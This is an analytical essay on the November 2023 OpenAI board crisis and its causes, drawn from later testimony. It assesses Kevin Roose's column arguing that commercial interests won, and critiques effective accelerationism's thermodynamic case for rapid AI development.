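# Kevin Roose on effective accelerationism and "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now"

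## The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 and what is now known of its causes

"A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now", a column by Kevin Roose that The New York Times published on 22 November 2023, is about the boardroom crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Over five days that month, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then lost control of the company and had to take him back. Roose argued that commercial interests had beaten the people who hoped to restrain AI through corporate governance. Less than three weeks later, he reported on effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

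Roose was then a technology columnist at the Times and co-host of its podcast "Hard Fork". Many readers already knew his reporting on AI, especially his long February 2023 exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced declarations of love for him.

### How OpenAI worked in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task, benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than a nonprofit could easily raise, so in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm that could take outside investment and capped investors' returns.

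Microsoft became the largest of these investors, with $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023. *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's book based on more than 300 interviews, reports that several Microsoft executives were willing to make the first investment but Bill Gates had doubts. He was not impressed by OpenAI's game-playing programs or its robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a bigger language model partly to win him over, so the need for capital was already shaping the research four years before the crisis. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retells this story in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

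On paper, none of this money gave investors control. The nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm, and could dismiss the chief executive. Its duty was to the mission, not to investors. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. Most of the directors had to be independent, and OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the firing that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

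This design appealed to safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want its development restrained or made safer first. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified years later that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors. But she said it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The directors did not work at OpenAI day to day, and most of what they knew came from the person they were supposed to supervise.

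By November 2023 the board had six members, so four votes made a majority. Three members worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement had come to focus on the dangers of AI.

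### 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday 17 November Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, getting ready to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked if he could help with anything. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job. He quit in protest, as Fortune (2023) reported.

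The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of sworn testimony from October 2025, has the fullest account of the weekend from inside the board. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed. The directors also discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, which would take over the leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other three directors were a lot more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

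Murati, meanwhile, was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI team, and the company was ready to hire their colleagues too. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published an open letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, over 90 percent of the company, according to a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had delivered the news of the firing three days earlier, also signed. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that day, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that Sutskever said he "deeply regrets"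 his part in the firing and threatened to quit unless the board resigned.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

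Microsoft still had no vote, but it had influence. Fortune (2023) reported that week that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for the new board. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella later acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. He described this input as suggestions.

### Why the board acted

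The board's statement gave no example of what Altman had been less than candid about. Nadella, whose company had billions at stake, testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" on the point. Many people guessed that the dispute was about safety. Press reports described arguments among employees over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, and two directors' links to effective altruism seemed to support that guess. Roose wrote his column amid this speculation. Evidence that has come out since points mainly to a different cause.

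In March 2024 OpenAI published the first official explanation of the firing, a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers had hired the firm, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had fired him in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance to respond.

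The lawyers' conclusions call for some caution. OpenAI never published the report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached them. The two directors who commissioned the report also got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. But the people who fired him largely agree with its main point, that the problem was trust.

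Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She repeated the core of this in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk lost (KTVU, *Live updates*), but most of the people involved in the crisis testified under oath. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to board oversight.

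Sutskever's evidence is the most detailed. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

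This supports part of the account that the journalist Keach Hagey published in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, and in a Wall Street Journal article taken from it. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman's removal, and he confirmed this in the deposition. She also wrote that he had expected the staff to cheer. He said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way, which would still have been a bad misjudgment.

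Hao found similar complaints from years earlier. By her account, after the 2019 Microsoft deal, some people on the team of Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them it would.

Much of the case against Altman came from Murati. She supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and several of its stories, including claims about why Altman had left the startup incubator Y Combinator and why Brockman had left the payments company Stripe. Sutskever checked neither claim with the people concerned, saying that it "didn't occur to me". He added that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but that he now understood the importance of firsthand knowledge. He also called the board inexperienced and the process rushed.

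Murati has since confirmed a good deal of this herself. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Toner was scathing about this, saying Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realizing that she would decide the outcome.

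Everyone involved has interests that could affect their account. Murati now runs her own AI company. Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but he still stood by his accusations against Altman, its chief executive. His account is harder to dismiss because it goes against his financial interest. Altman denies the accusations. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board".

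### Where distrust and safety overlapped

Safety played some part in the crisis, because several of the things the directors believed Altman had been dishonest about were safety matters.

The clearest case is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. An internal safety board was supposed to review new models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Sutskever's memo has a section on the same dispute, but the evidence behind it is thin. He had never asked the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it.

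The release of ChatGPT is another example. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released it in 2022 without telling them. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.) Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also counts the release of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs for the board.

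A fourth episode began in October 2023, when Toner published an academic paper that praised Anthropic and implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her. Altman's conduct in the dispute alarmed the board and added to its distrust of him. According to McCauley's testimony, he misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner gone.

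So WilmerHale's finding can be accurate but incomplete. Neither Toner's description of the pattern nor the opening charge in Sutskever's memo mentions the speed of OpenAI's research, and the directors do not seem to have fired Altman to stop a particular product. They fired him because they did not believe what he told them, and safety was one of the main subjects on which they needed to be able to believe him. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, made the general point at the trial that a board cannot accept a false statement that a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe.

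Their views on AI also made mistakes seem more dangerous. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their oversight of the for-profit arm just when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever testified that the way Altman behaved got in the way of building AGI safely, as it would with any other ambitious project. A board that expected OpenAI to go on making a useful chatbot might have put up with a difficult chief executive, but these directors thought they were overseeing the construction of AGI. Because of that belief, some of them were willing, the weekend after the firing, to consider handing the company's leadership to a rival, and Toner was willing to say that the company's destruction could serve the mission.

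## Roose's column: the argument that commercial interests had won

Portside's *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now* reprints Roose's column in full. The column is well under a thousand words and contains much more argument than reporting.

### What Roose argued

Roose starts with two views of AI. In one, AI is a tool, the successor to the steam engine, electricity and the personal computer, and it will make money for businesses that use it well. In the other, it is closer to "an alien life form", a leviathan that people are summoning out of neural networks and must restrain before it kills them. Roose says the struggle at OpenAI was "most importantly" a fight between these views, and that Altman's return apparently ended it with a win for "Team Capitalism" over "Team Leviathan".

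Roose's evidence is mostly about who sat on OpenAI's board. He treats Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as typical of the academics, futurists and computer scientists who were thinking about AI a decade earlier. Many of these people were close to effective altruism, and they regarded the technology with fear and awe. He thinks this attitude explains why the nonprofit board kept its power over the company even after OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. At the time, many people in the industry considered protecting AI from capitalism so important that it belonged in the bylaws.

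After 2019, AI went from a thought experiment to products like ChatGPT that millions of people used. The biggest technology companies were racing each other, and businesses were spending billions in the hope of cutting labor costs. To Roose, Taylor and Summers looked like the directors anyone would expect at a company in this business. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board when it sold the company to Musk. Summers, whom Roose calls "the Ur-capitalist", had said that technological change was "net good" for society.

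Roose wrote that cautious people might still join the new board, but they would have no veto and could not shut the company down instantly. They would have to balance their wishes against those of executives and investors. This was good news for Microsoft and the thousands of businesses that relied on OpenAI, because a conventional board was less likely to destroy the company suddenly.

Roose then says that the result was "perhaps" inevitable because, with so much money at stake, people who wanted to slow such an important technology were unlikely to govern it for long. He sees a few traces of the older attitude, which he calls the "last vestiges" of an era. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and an open-source movement wanted to keep AI free of corporate control. He ends the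 column with "Now, the utopians are in the driver's seat. Full speed ahead."

Only a small part of this is reported fact: who joined the board, who left, and that people expected Microsoft to get a larger voice and possibly a seat. Microsoft soon got a non-voting observer seat. Roose infers that two visions of AI caused the fight and that the departing directors stood for one of them. The lost veto and the "full speed ahead" are predictions.

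Roose's claim about the veto was a prediction, not a report of a legal change. The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI when he wrote, and a week later Taylor was only promising to "enhance the governance structure", as Fortune reported. The new directors had inherited the power to fire the chief executive, but Roose predicted that they wouldn't use it as the old ones had. The choice of directors supported him, and Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission* (2023) also describes a board that now looked much more like those of other companies. Still, one of the three directors, D'Angelo, had voted to fire Altman only days before.

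### Why the board's legal power was worth so little

Roose says that money was at stake, but he does not explain how commercial interests prevailed over a board that answered to no investor. Other writers had already explained this. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who wrote that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none. "But they have the money," he added. The directors could control OpenAI's legal entities forever, he wrote, but there would be little point if everyone had left to join Altman at Microsoft.

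OpenAI's weakness began with its need for capital. In its first years it raised only $130 million in donations toward a goal of $1 billion, according to law professor Katharina Pistor's *In AI, capital wins again* in The Jordan Times. Microsoft had since pledged $13 billion, but it had not yet delivered much of that, and a large part was credits for its cloud computers. So OpenAI depended, and would continue to depend, on Microsoft for the machines that trained and ran its models.

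Microsoft was less dependent on OpenAI. Technology analyst Ben Thompson pointed out in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* that Microsoft had a perpetual license to everything OpenAI had built short of AGI. This included the source code and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Microsoft lacked the people who could take the work further.

Those people had a lot of money to lose. OpenAI paid them partly in "profit participation units", a claim on future profits, which SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* valued at more than $10 million for key employees. Investors led by Thrive Capital were also about to buy up to $1 billion of stock from employees and other holders, at a company valuation of $86 billion. They had not yet sent the money when the board fired Altman, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without him.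 The Information reported that the sale was back on after he returned.

The employees wrote in their letter, quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them. The offer was serious. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours and had put the cost of hiring the team at nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives a figure of up to $29 billion. Salesforce also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported.

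The board could dismiss its chief executive but could not make employees work for a new one. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats, according to California Insider. Her testimony is the best evidence that this pressure worked, because she was one of the directors who gave way. Thompson had reached the same conclusion before Altman returned. He wrote that the directors "ultimately had no leverage" because they had no capital of their own, and that one could argue Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI for nothing.

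Some of the pressure may have been a bluff. Sohail, citing another outlet's reporting, wrote that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some felt pressed to sign the letter. But the directors had no safe way to find out. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Courthouse News reported that he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman and keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft could protect its investment whether Altman worked there or at OpenAI. The members of "Team Capitalism" did not need to coordinate, because the employees had their own reasons to want Altman back and Microsoft had its own reasons to make room for him. Together, these were enough to defeat the board.

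All this makes the outcome look likely, but I wouldn't call it inevitable for every nonprofit that owns a business. Aspan mentions Patagonia and Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit lives off the company's earnings. She cites the financial journalist Felix Salmon, who thought OpenAI was different because its nonprofit and for-profit parts had mismatched goals. OpenAI also had to keep raising billions from outsiders, which put its nonprofit in a much weaker position than one whose company funds itself.

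### Objections to the argument

OpenAI was unusual among AI companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft had ordinary corporate boards, so much of the industry had no Team Leviathan to defeat. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, called the episode "an early skirmish in a war for the future" in The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI*.

In Roose's defense, OpenAI was the best-known AI company and its board had an unusually strong legal position. If that board could not resist commercial interests, a weaker one probably couldn't either. Other AI companies also depended on larger ones. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* describes an industry built on methods that need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which the cloud giants own. Anthropic had deals with both Google and Amazon, and Thompson thought it looked "increasingly tenuous as a standalone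 entity".

That is a good reply about corporate governance, but Roose doesn't discuss regulation in his column. The WIRED article *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* covers what governments were doing that same week. The US Federal Trade Commission voted to let its staff compel documents and testimony from companies selling AI services. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of large general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, disagreed and thought the crisis proved that "we cannot rely on visionary CEOs". Roberto Tallarita, a law professor whose argument Board Agenda summarized, wrote that even the most creative corporate governance could not replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long run. Roose's title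 therefore claims too much, because he had good evidence that one company's charter had failed to restrain it, but not about whether laws could.

Altman is a bigger problem for Roose's division into two teams. In January 2023, Altman said that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023). That June, he said he lost sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT had already been "really bad". He also did not want to take OpenAI public soon, because a company with superintelligence might make decisions that stock-market investors "would view very strangely" (both remarks in Fortune, 2023). In these remarks he sounds like a member of Team Leviathan. Sutskever helped to fire Altman and then signed the letter for his return. Many people in the industry thought AI was dangerous but were building it as a business anyway.

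Roose could answer that the teams differ in what they do when caution costs money. The journalist Max Read (2023) made a version of this case, arguing that talk of extinction had been useful to executives until it got in the way of returns. In his account, it had advertised the power of their products, helped to recruit researchers who believed in the danger, drawn attention away from more immediate complaints, and supported regulation that would protect established companies. Read expected Altman's circle to talk less about extinction, and doubted that Altman would still sign the open letter about extinction risk that he had signed earlier that year.

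This preserves the division into two teams, but it relies on a guess about whether Altman was sincere. Roose would have done better to argue only that, whatever Altman believed about the danger, the people with the formal power to overrule him had just tried to do so and failed.

Roose's account of what caused the fight is less well supported. There is now strong evidence that the board acted mainly from distrust, and some of it was public when he wrote. Shear had said that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Thompson had quoted a column by the journalist Eric Newcomer, whose sources described a breakdown of trust. The line under Roose's headline is more qualified than his text, describing the fight as "at least partly" about visions of AI.

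Roose's conclusion that commercial interests won does not depend on why the board fired Altman. Microsoft's offer and the threatened share sale would have put the same pressure on the board whatever its reason. If anything, distrust as the motive makes the result look worse, because boards commonly dismiss executives they think are dishonest, and this one could not keep Altman out.

It is harder to say whether a more capable board would also have lost. The directors gave their employees almost no explanation, and the employees' letter accused them of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission". David Shrier, a business professor at Imperial College London who has sat on several technology company boards, thought OpenAI had outgrown its directors' ability to oversee it. IMD, a Swiss business school, argued in a commentary that the directors' clumsiness did not make them wrong.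 Nor does their defeat prove that a well-prepared board would have failed. Roose's argument is probably the stronger one, because no explanation would have removed the employees' financial stake in Altman's return. But a board with evidence to show and a successor in place might have kept enough employees to survive.

### Other verdicts at the time

Few commentators disputed that commercial interests had won. The blogger Jason Kottke wrote, much as Roose had, "The money won, full steam ahead." Pistor wrote, without Roose's "perhaps", that a small nonprofit "never stood a chance" because capital usually prevails when visions for a new product compete. Her other examples came from finance, including the asset manager BlackRock, which had predicted a "tectonic shift" toward sustainable investing and then retreated from it.

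Scientific American's opinion essay *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* was angrier. It blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" for stripping the nonprofit of its power, and concluded that venture capitalists and Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. This goes well beyond the evidence. An observer without a vote has influence but not control, and the essay barely discusses the hundreds of employees whose threat to leave did much to bring Altman back.

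Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, saw some good in the outcome. In June 2023 Altman had cited the board's power to fire him as a safeguard. *Sam Altman's Second Coming* quotes Ord as saying, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." But if the board had been powerless all along, he thought, exposing this was "probably a good thing". Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethical AI team, was also partly glad, because the episode showed that government action was needed. For anyone who shares the safety advocates' fears, this reading is more useful than Roose's, because some of the protection they seemed to lose that week had never really existed.

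Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, thought the directors were the danger. He wrote in The Information that their "religion" of effective altruism could have set back AI's benefits, including free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Khosla had an obvious financial interest in saying so. But his example makes sense of Roose's odd choice to end by calling the winners "utopians" after describing them as dealmakers and capitalists. Khosla expected AI to transform human life, and his firm owned part of the company he thought would do it. Roose's first vision of AI likewise combined the promise of a new era of prosperity with "gobs of money".

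The word suits Taylor and Summers less well, and other writers separated the capitalists from the utopians. WIRED's reporters thought that AI startups now felt "less like utopian projects" and more like conventional businesses. Thompson had long hoped for that change. He wrote that answering to shareholders "holds the more messianic impulses in check", and it made him nervous that Altman owned no equity in OpenAI. Thompson saw the capitalists as a restraint on the utopians, while Roose treated them as the same people. Read also distinguished the two, suggesting in a footnote that online enthusiasts for "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, were splitting into factions because they had begun to see that executives like Altman cared more about profit than about ushering in the future.

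## Roose's report on effective accelerationism

"This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go" appeared in The New York Times on 10 December 2023, eighteen days after Roose's column on OpenAI. Unlike the column, it is mostly reporting. A blog, The Low-Down, reprinted the whole text under its own headline, *AI's "Effective Acceleration" Cult Wants Unregulated Growth, Safety Be Damned*.

The article opens at a party called "Keep A.I. Open", held before the firing. On a Monday night in November, a few hours after OpenAI's developer event in San Francisco, hundreds of AI enthusiasts filled a three-story nightclub nearby. The musician Grimes was the DJ. A banner read "Accelerate or Die", and a sign combined a diagram of a neural network with the motto "Come and Take It". Roose calls the gathering a coming-out party for effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "e-ack").

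Roose defines e/acc as a movement devoted to technological progress with no gatekeepers, and says its members think AI's benefits far outweigh its harms. They would rather AI software be open source, for anyone to use and change, than controlled by big corporations. They call people who fear AI "doomers" and people who want to slow it down "decels".

Roose had first heard of e/acc about a year earlier and had dismissed it as "a bunch of Twitter-addicted techies with persecution complexes". He began to take it seriously when powerful people joined, so its influence changed his mind more than its arguments did. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took part in the movement's online conversations and added "e/acc" to his profile. Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, signaled his support, and Altman joked to the movement's best-known account, "you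 cannot outaccelerate me." Officials in Washington were also warning about it. The Free Press quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, saying it was "too dangerous" to embrace with AI.

Amjad Masad, who ran the AI coding company Replit and had invested in the start-up of an e/acc founder, told Roose he liked the movement as a "meme counterweight" to gloom about AI. Rochelle Shen, another founder, had found effective altruism (EA) stuffy and said e/acc was "fun to be around". Roose notes that both were praising e/acc's mood rather than its ideas. The critics he quotes were more worried about the ideas. Peter S. Park, an AI researcher at MIT who ran a safety advocacy group, called e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with A.I." Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, had preferred it as an ironic joke, before it started turning into an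 earnest libertarian movement. Even Grimes said she had been "dj-ing in enemy territory".

She proposed an alternative, "a/acc", for aligned acceleration, in which machines would act according to human values. Another offshoot, "bio/acc", was for people who wanted to enhance human biology. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, favored another, "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for "defensive", among other things. Roose describes d/acc as a compromise that stays optimistic about technology but takes its risks seriously.

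### Where the movement came from

E/acc grew out of late-night voice chats on Twitter. Two anonymous users, Beff Jezos (a pun on Jeff Bezos) and Bayeslord, hosted one in May 2022. The first chats drew fewer than ten people, according to The Free Press. By the end of 2023, some had as many as 10,000 listeners. The week before Roose's article, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a 31-year-old physicist who had worked at Google and now ran an AI hardware start-up called Extropic.

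The name was a jab at EA, but Verdon was also complaining about his own industry. He thought big technology companies crushed talented engineers with bureaucracy and that public hostility made them ashamed of their work. Roose quotes his answer: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that Verdon left his job, sold his car, moved in with his parents and borrowed money to buy $100,000 worth of chips.

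Roose traces some of e/acc's ideas to ordinary techno-libertarianism and some to older Silicon Valley groups such as the Extropians. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines Extropianism as the belief that people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds. The Extropian influence is easy to confirm, since Verdon's company has a name derived from the Extropians' and Giulio Prisco, who took part in the Extropian mailing lists, writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is really about "all the things we used to discuss" there.

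The other influence on e/acc is the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote that capitalism and AI would together reach a "techno-capital singularity" beyond human control. Roose says Land had fallen out of favor after endorsing far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism, but Andreessen still listed him among his heroes that October. E/acc's founders want capitalism to continue and speed up, unlike much of the older accelerationism. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term "accelerationism," defines the movement by its hope of using technology to reach a postcapitalist future (*The Corpse of Accelerationism*, 2025).

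### The argument from thermodynamics

Roose quotes the founders' aim to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness" but leaves out their reasons for it. They give these in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord published on 10 July 2022. (The line Roose quotes is not in the *Notes*, which refer readers to an older "original post by Swarthy".)

The founders' argument begins with the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who studied matter that receives a steady supply of energy from outside. He found that, under some conditions, such matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing this energy and giving it off as heat, a process known as dissipative adaptation. From this they conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Free energy is energy that can do useful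 work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.

They then apply the principle to almost everything. They argue that physics favors life because living things capture energy and copy themselves, and that evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence helps living things find more resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms", and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the ones useful to civilization.

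Their case against regulation relies on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, a population's average fitness changes in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. They argue that regulation suppresses variety and therefore slows adaptation, and that no regulator could model such a complex system well enough to steer it. They say people should instead follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations that use more energy. These civilizations need not be human, since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

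The physics gives this little support. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in England's derivation but argues that it predicts very little. England started from a 1999 result by the physicist G. E. Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with that of its exact reverse. If the process gives off entropy ΔS, in suitable units, it is e^ΔS times as likely as the reverse. This is why billiard balls that have rolled to a stop never roll back to where they started.

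England extended the result to compare two possible end states. Which is likelier depends on four things:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, with closer being likelier
- how easily each could turn back into the starting state
- how much energy the system dissipates on average on the way there
- how consistent that dissipation is across the possible routes

More dissipation makes a state likelier if the other three are equal, but the founders write as if they always were.

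The essay tests the idea on a tree, sealed off with its soil so that only light and heat can get in or out. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it lands on leaves or bare ground, so the tree makes almost no difference to the entropy produced, and in time it dies and rots. Mercury takes in roughly as much total sunlight as Earth and turns it into heat without any life. The universe does not meet England's conditions, because nothing outside it is known to supply it with energy. England's theory can allow for life on Earth, but predicting whether a planet would develop life would still require studying its chemistry.

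Even if physics did favor ever-larger civilizations, it would not follow that people ought to help. Nature had a "penchant for infant death", as the essay puts it, and people did not accept that. One commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. The essay also points out that someone who falls out of a plane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If acceleration were a law of that kind, it would not need a movement. If people can slow it down, as e/acc supporters fear, they need a reason not to, and thermodynamics does not provide one. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects to this sense of inevitability on political grounds, because it puts a supposed technological imperative above human dignity.

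Verdon has better arguments. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that people cooperate more during growth than when dividing a shrinking pie, and that believing in a better future makes it more likely. These are ordinary reasons to want growth, and people can weigh them against the risks without physics. The argument about variety also has some force, since regulators often understand new technologies poorly. But selection improves a population by eliminating failures, which is bearable when the failures are companies, whereas safety advocates worry about a failure that nobody would survive.

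Roose reports that critics accuse Verdon and other e/acc founders of thinking a rogue AI could wipe out humanity and say they "aren't bothered" by it. The blogger's summary at the top of the reprint states this as fact, without mentioning the critics. A month earlier, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) had said more bluntly that, if one takes AGI seriously, e/acc aims to speed up humanity's replacement and extinction.

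The founders' own statements are less alarming, though not entirely reassuring. Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or near zero, and Asparouhova reports that both founders supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. But the *Notes* describe some of the movement, including Beff, as "post-humanists" who think intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. The *Notes* also say there is no need to worry that the successors might be unconscious "zombies", because evolution would put zombies at a disadvantage. England's equation has nothing to do with consciousness, so this is just a hope. Verdon does not seem to want AI to kill anyone, but he does not seem to mind much whether the intelligent beings of the far future are human.

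### Andreessen's version

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on his firm's website on 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) borrows a lot from e/acc. He calls the market a form of intelligence, praises "embracing variance", uses Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", and puts Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first in his list of "patron saints". But he leaves out e/acc's thermodynamics and bases his case for acceleration on human welfare.

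Marc Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "serves us". He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. He also wants the population to grow to at least 50 billion, because he considers people "the ultimate resource". The founders of effective accelerationism, by contrast, thought that even a strict commitment to transhumanism, the technological enhancement of human beings, was "awfully anthropocentric".

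Andreessen's argument is easier to test than theirs because it depends on what happens to people. He says that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He counts only the deaths that delay might cause. If AI could cause a catastrophe, haste might cause deaths too, and the manifesto does not compare the two risks. It lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

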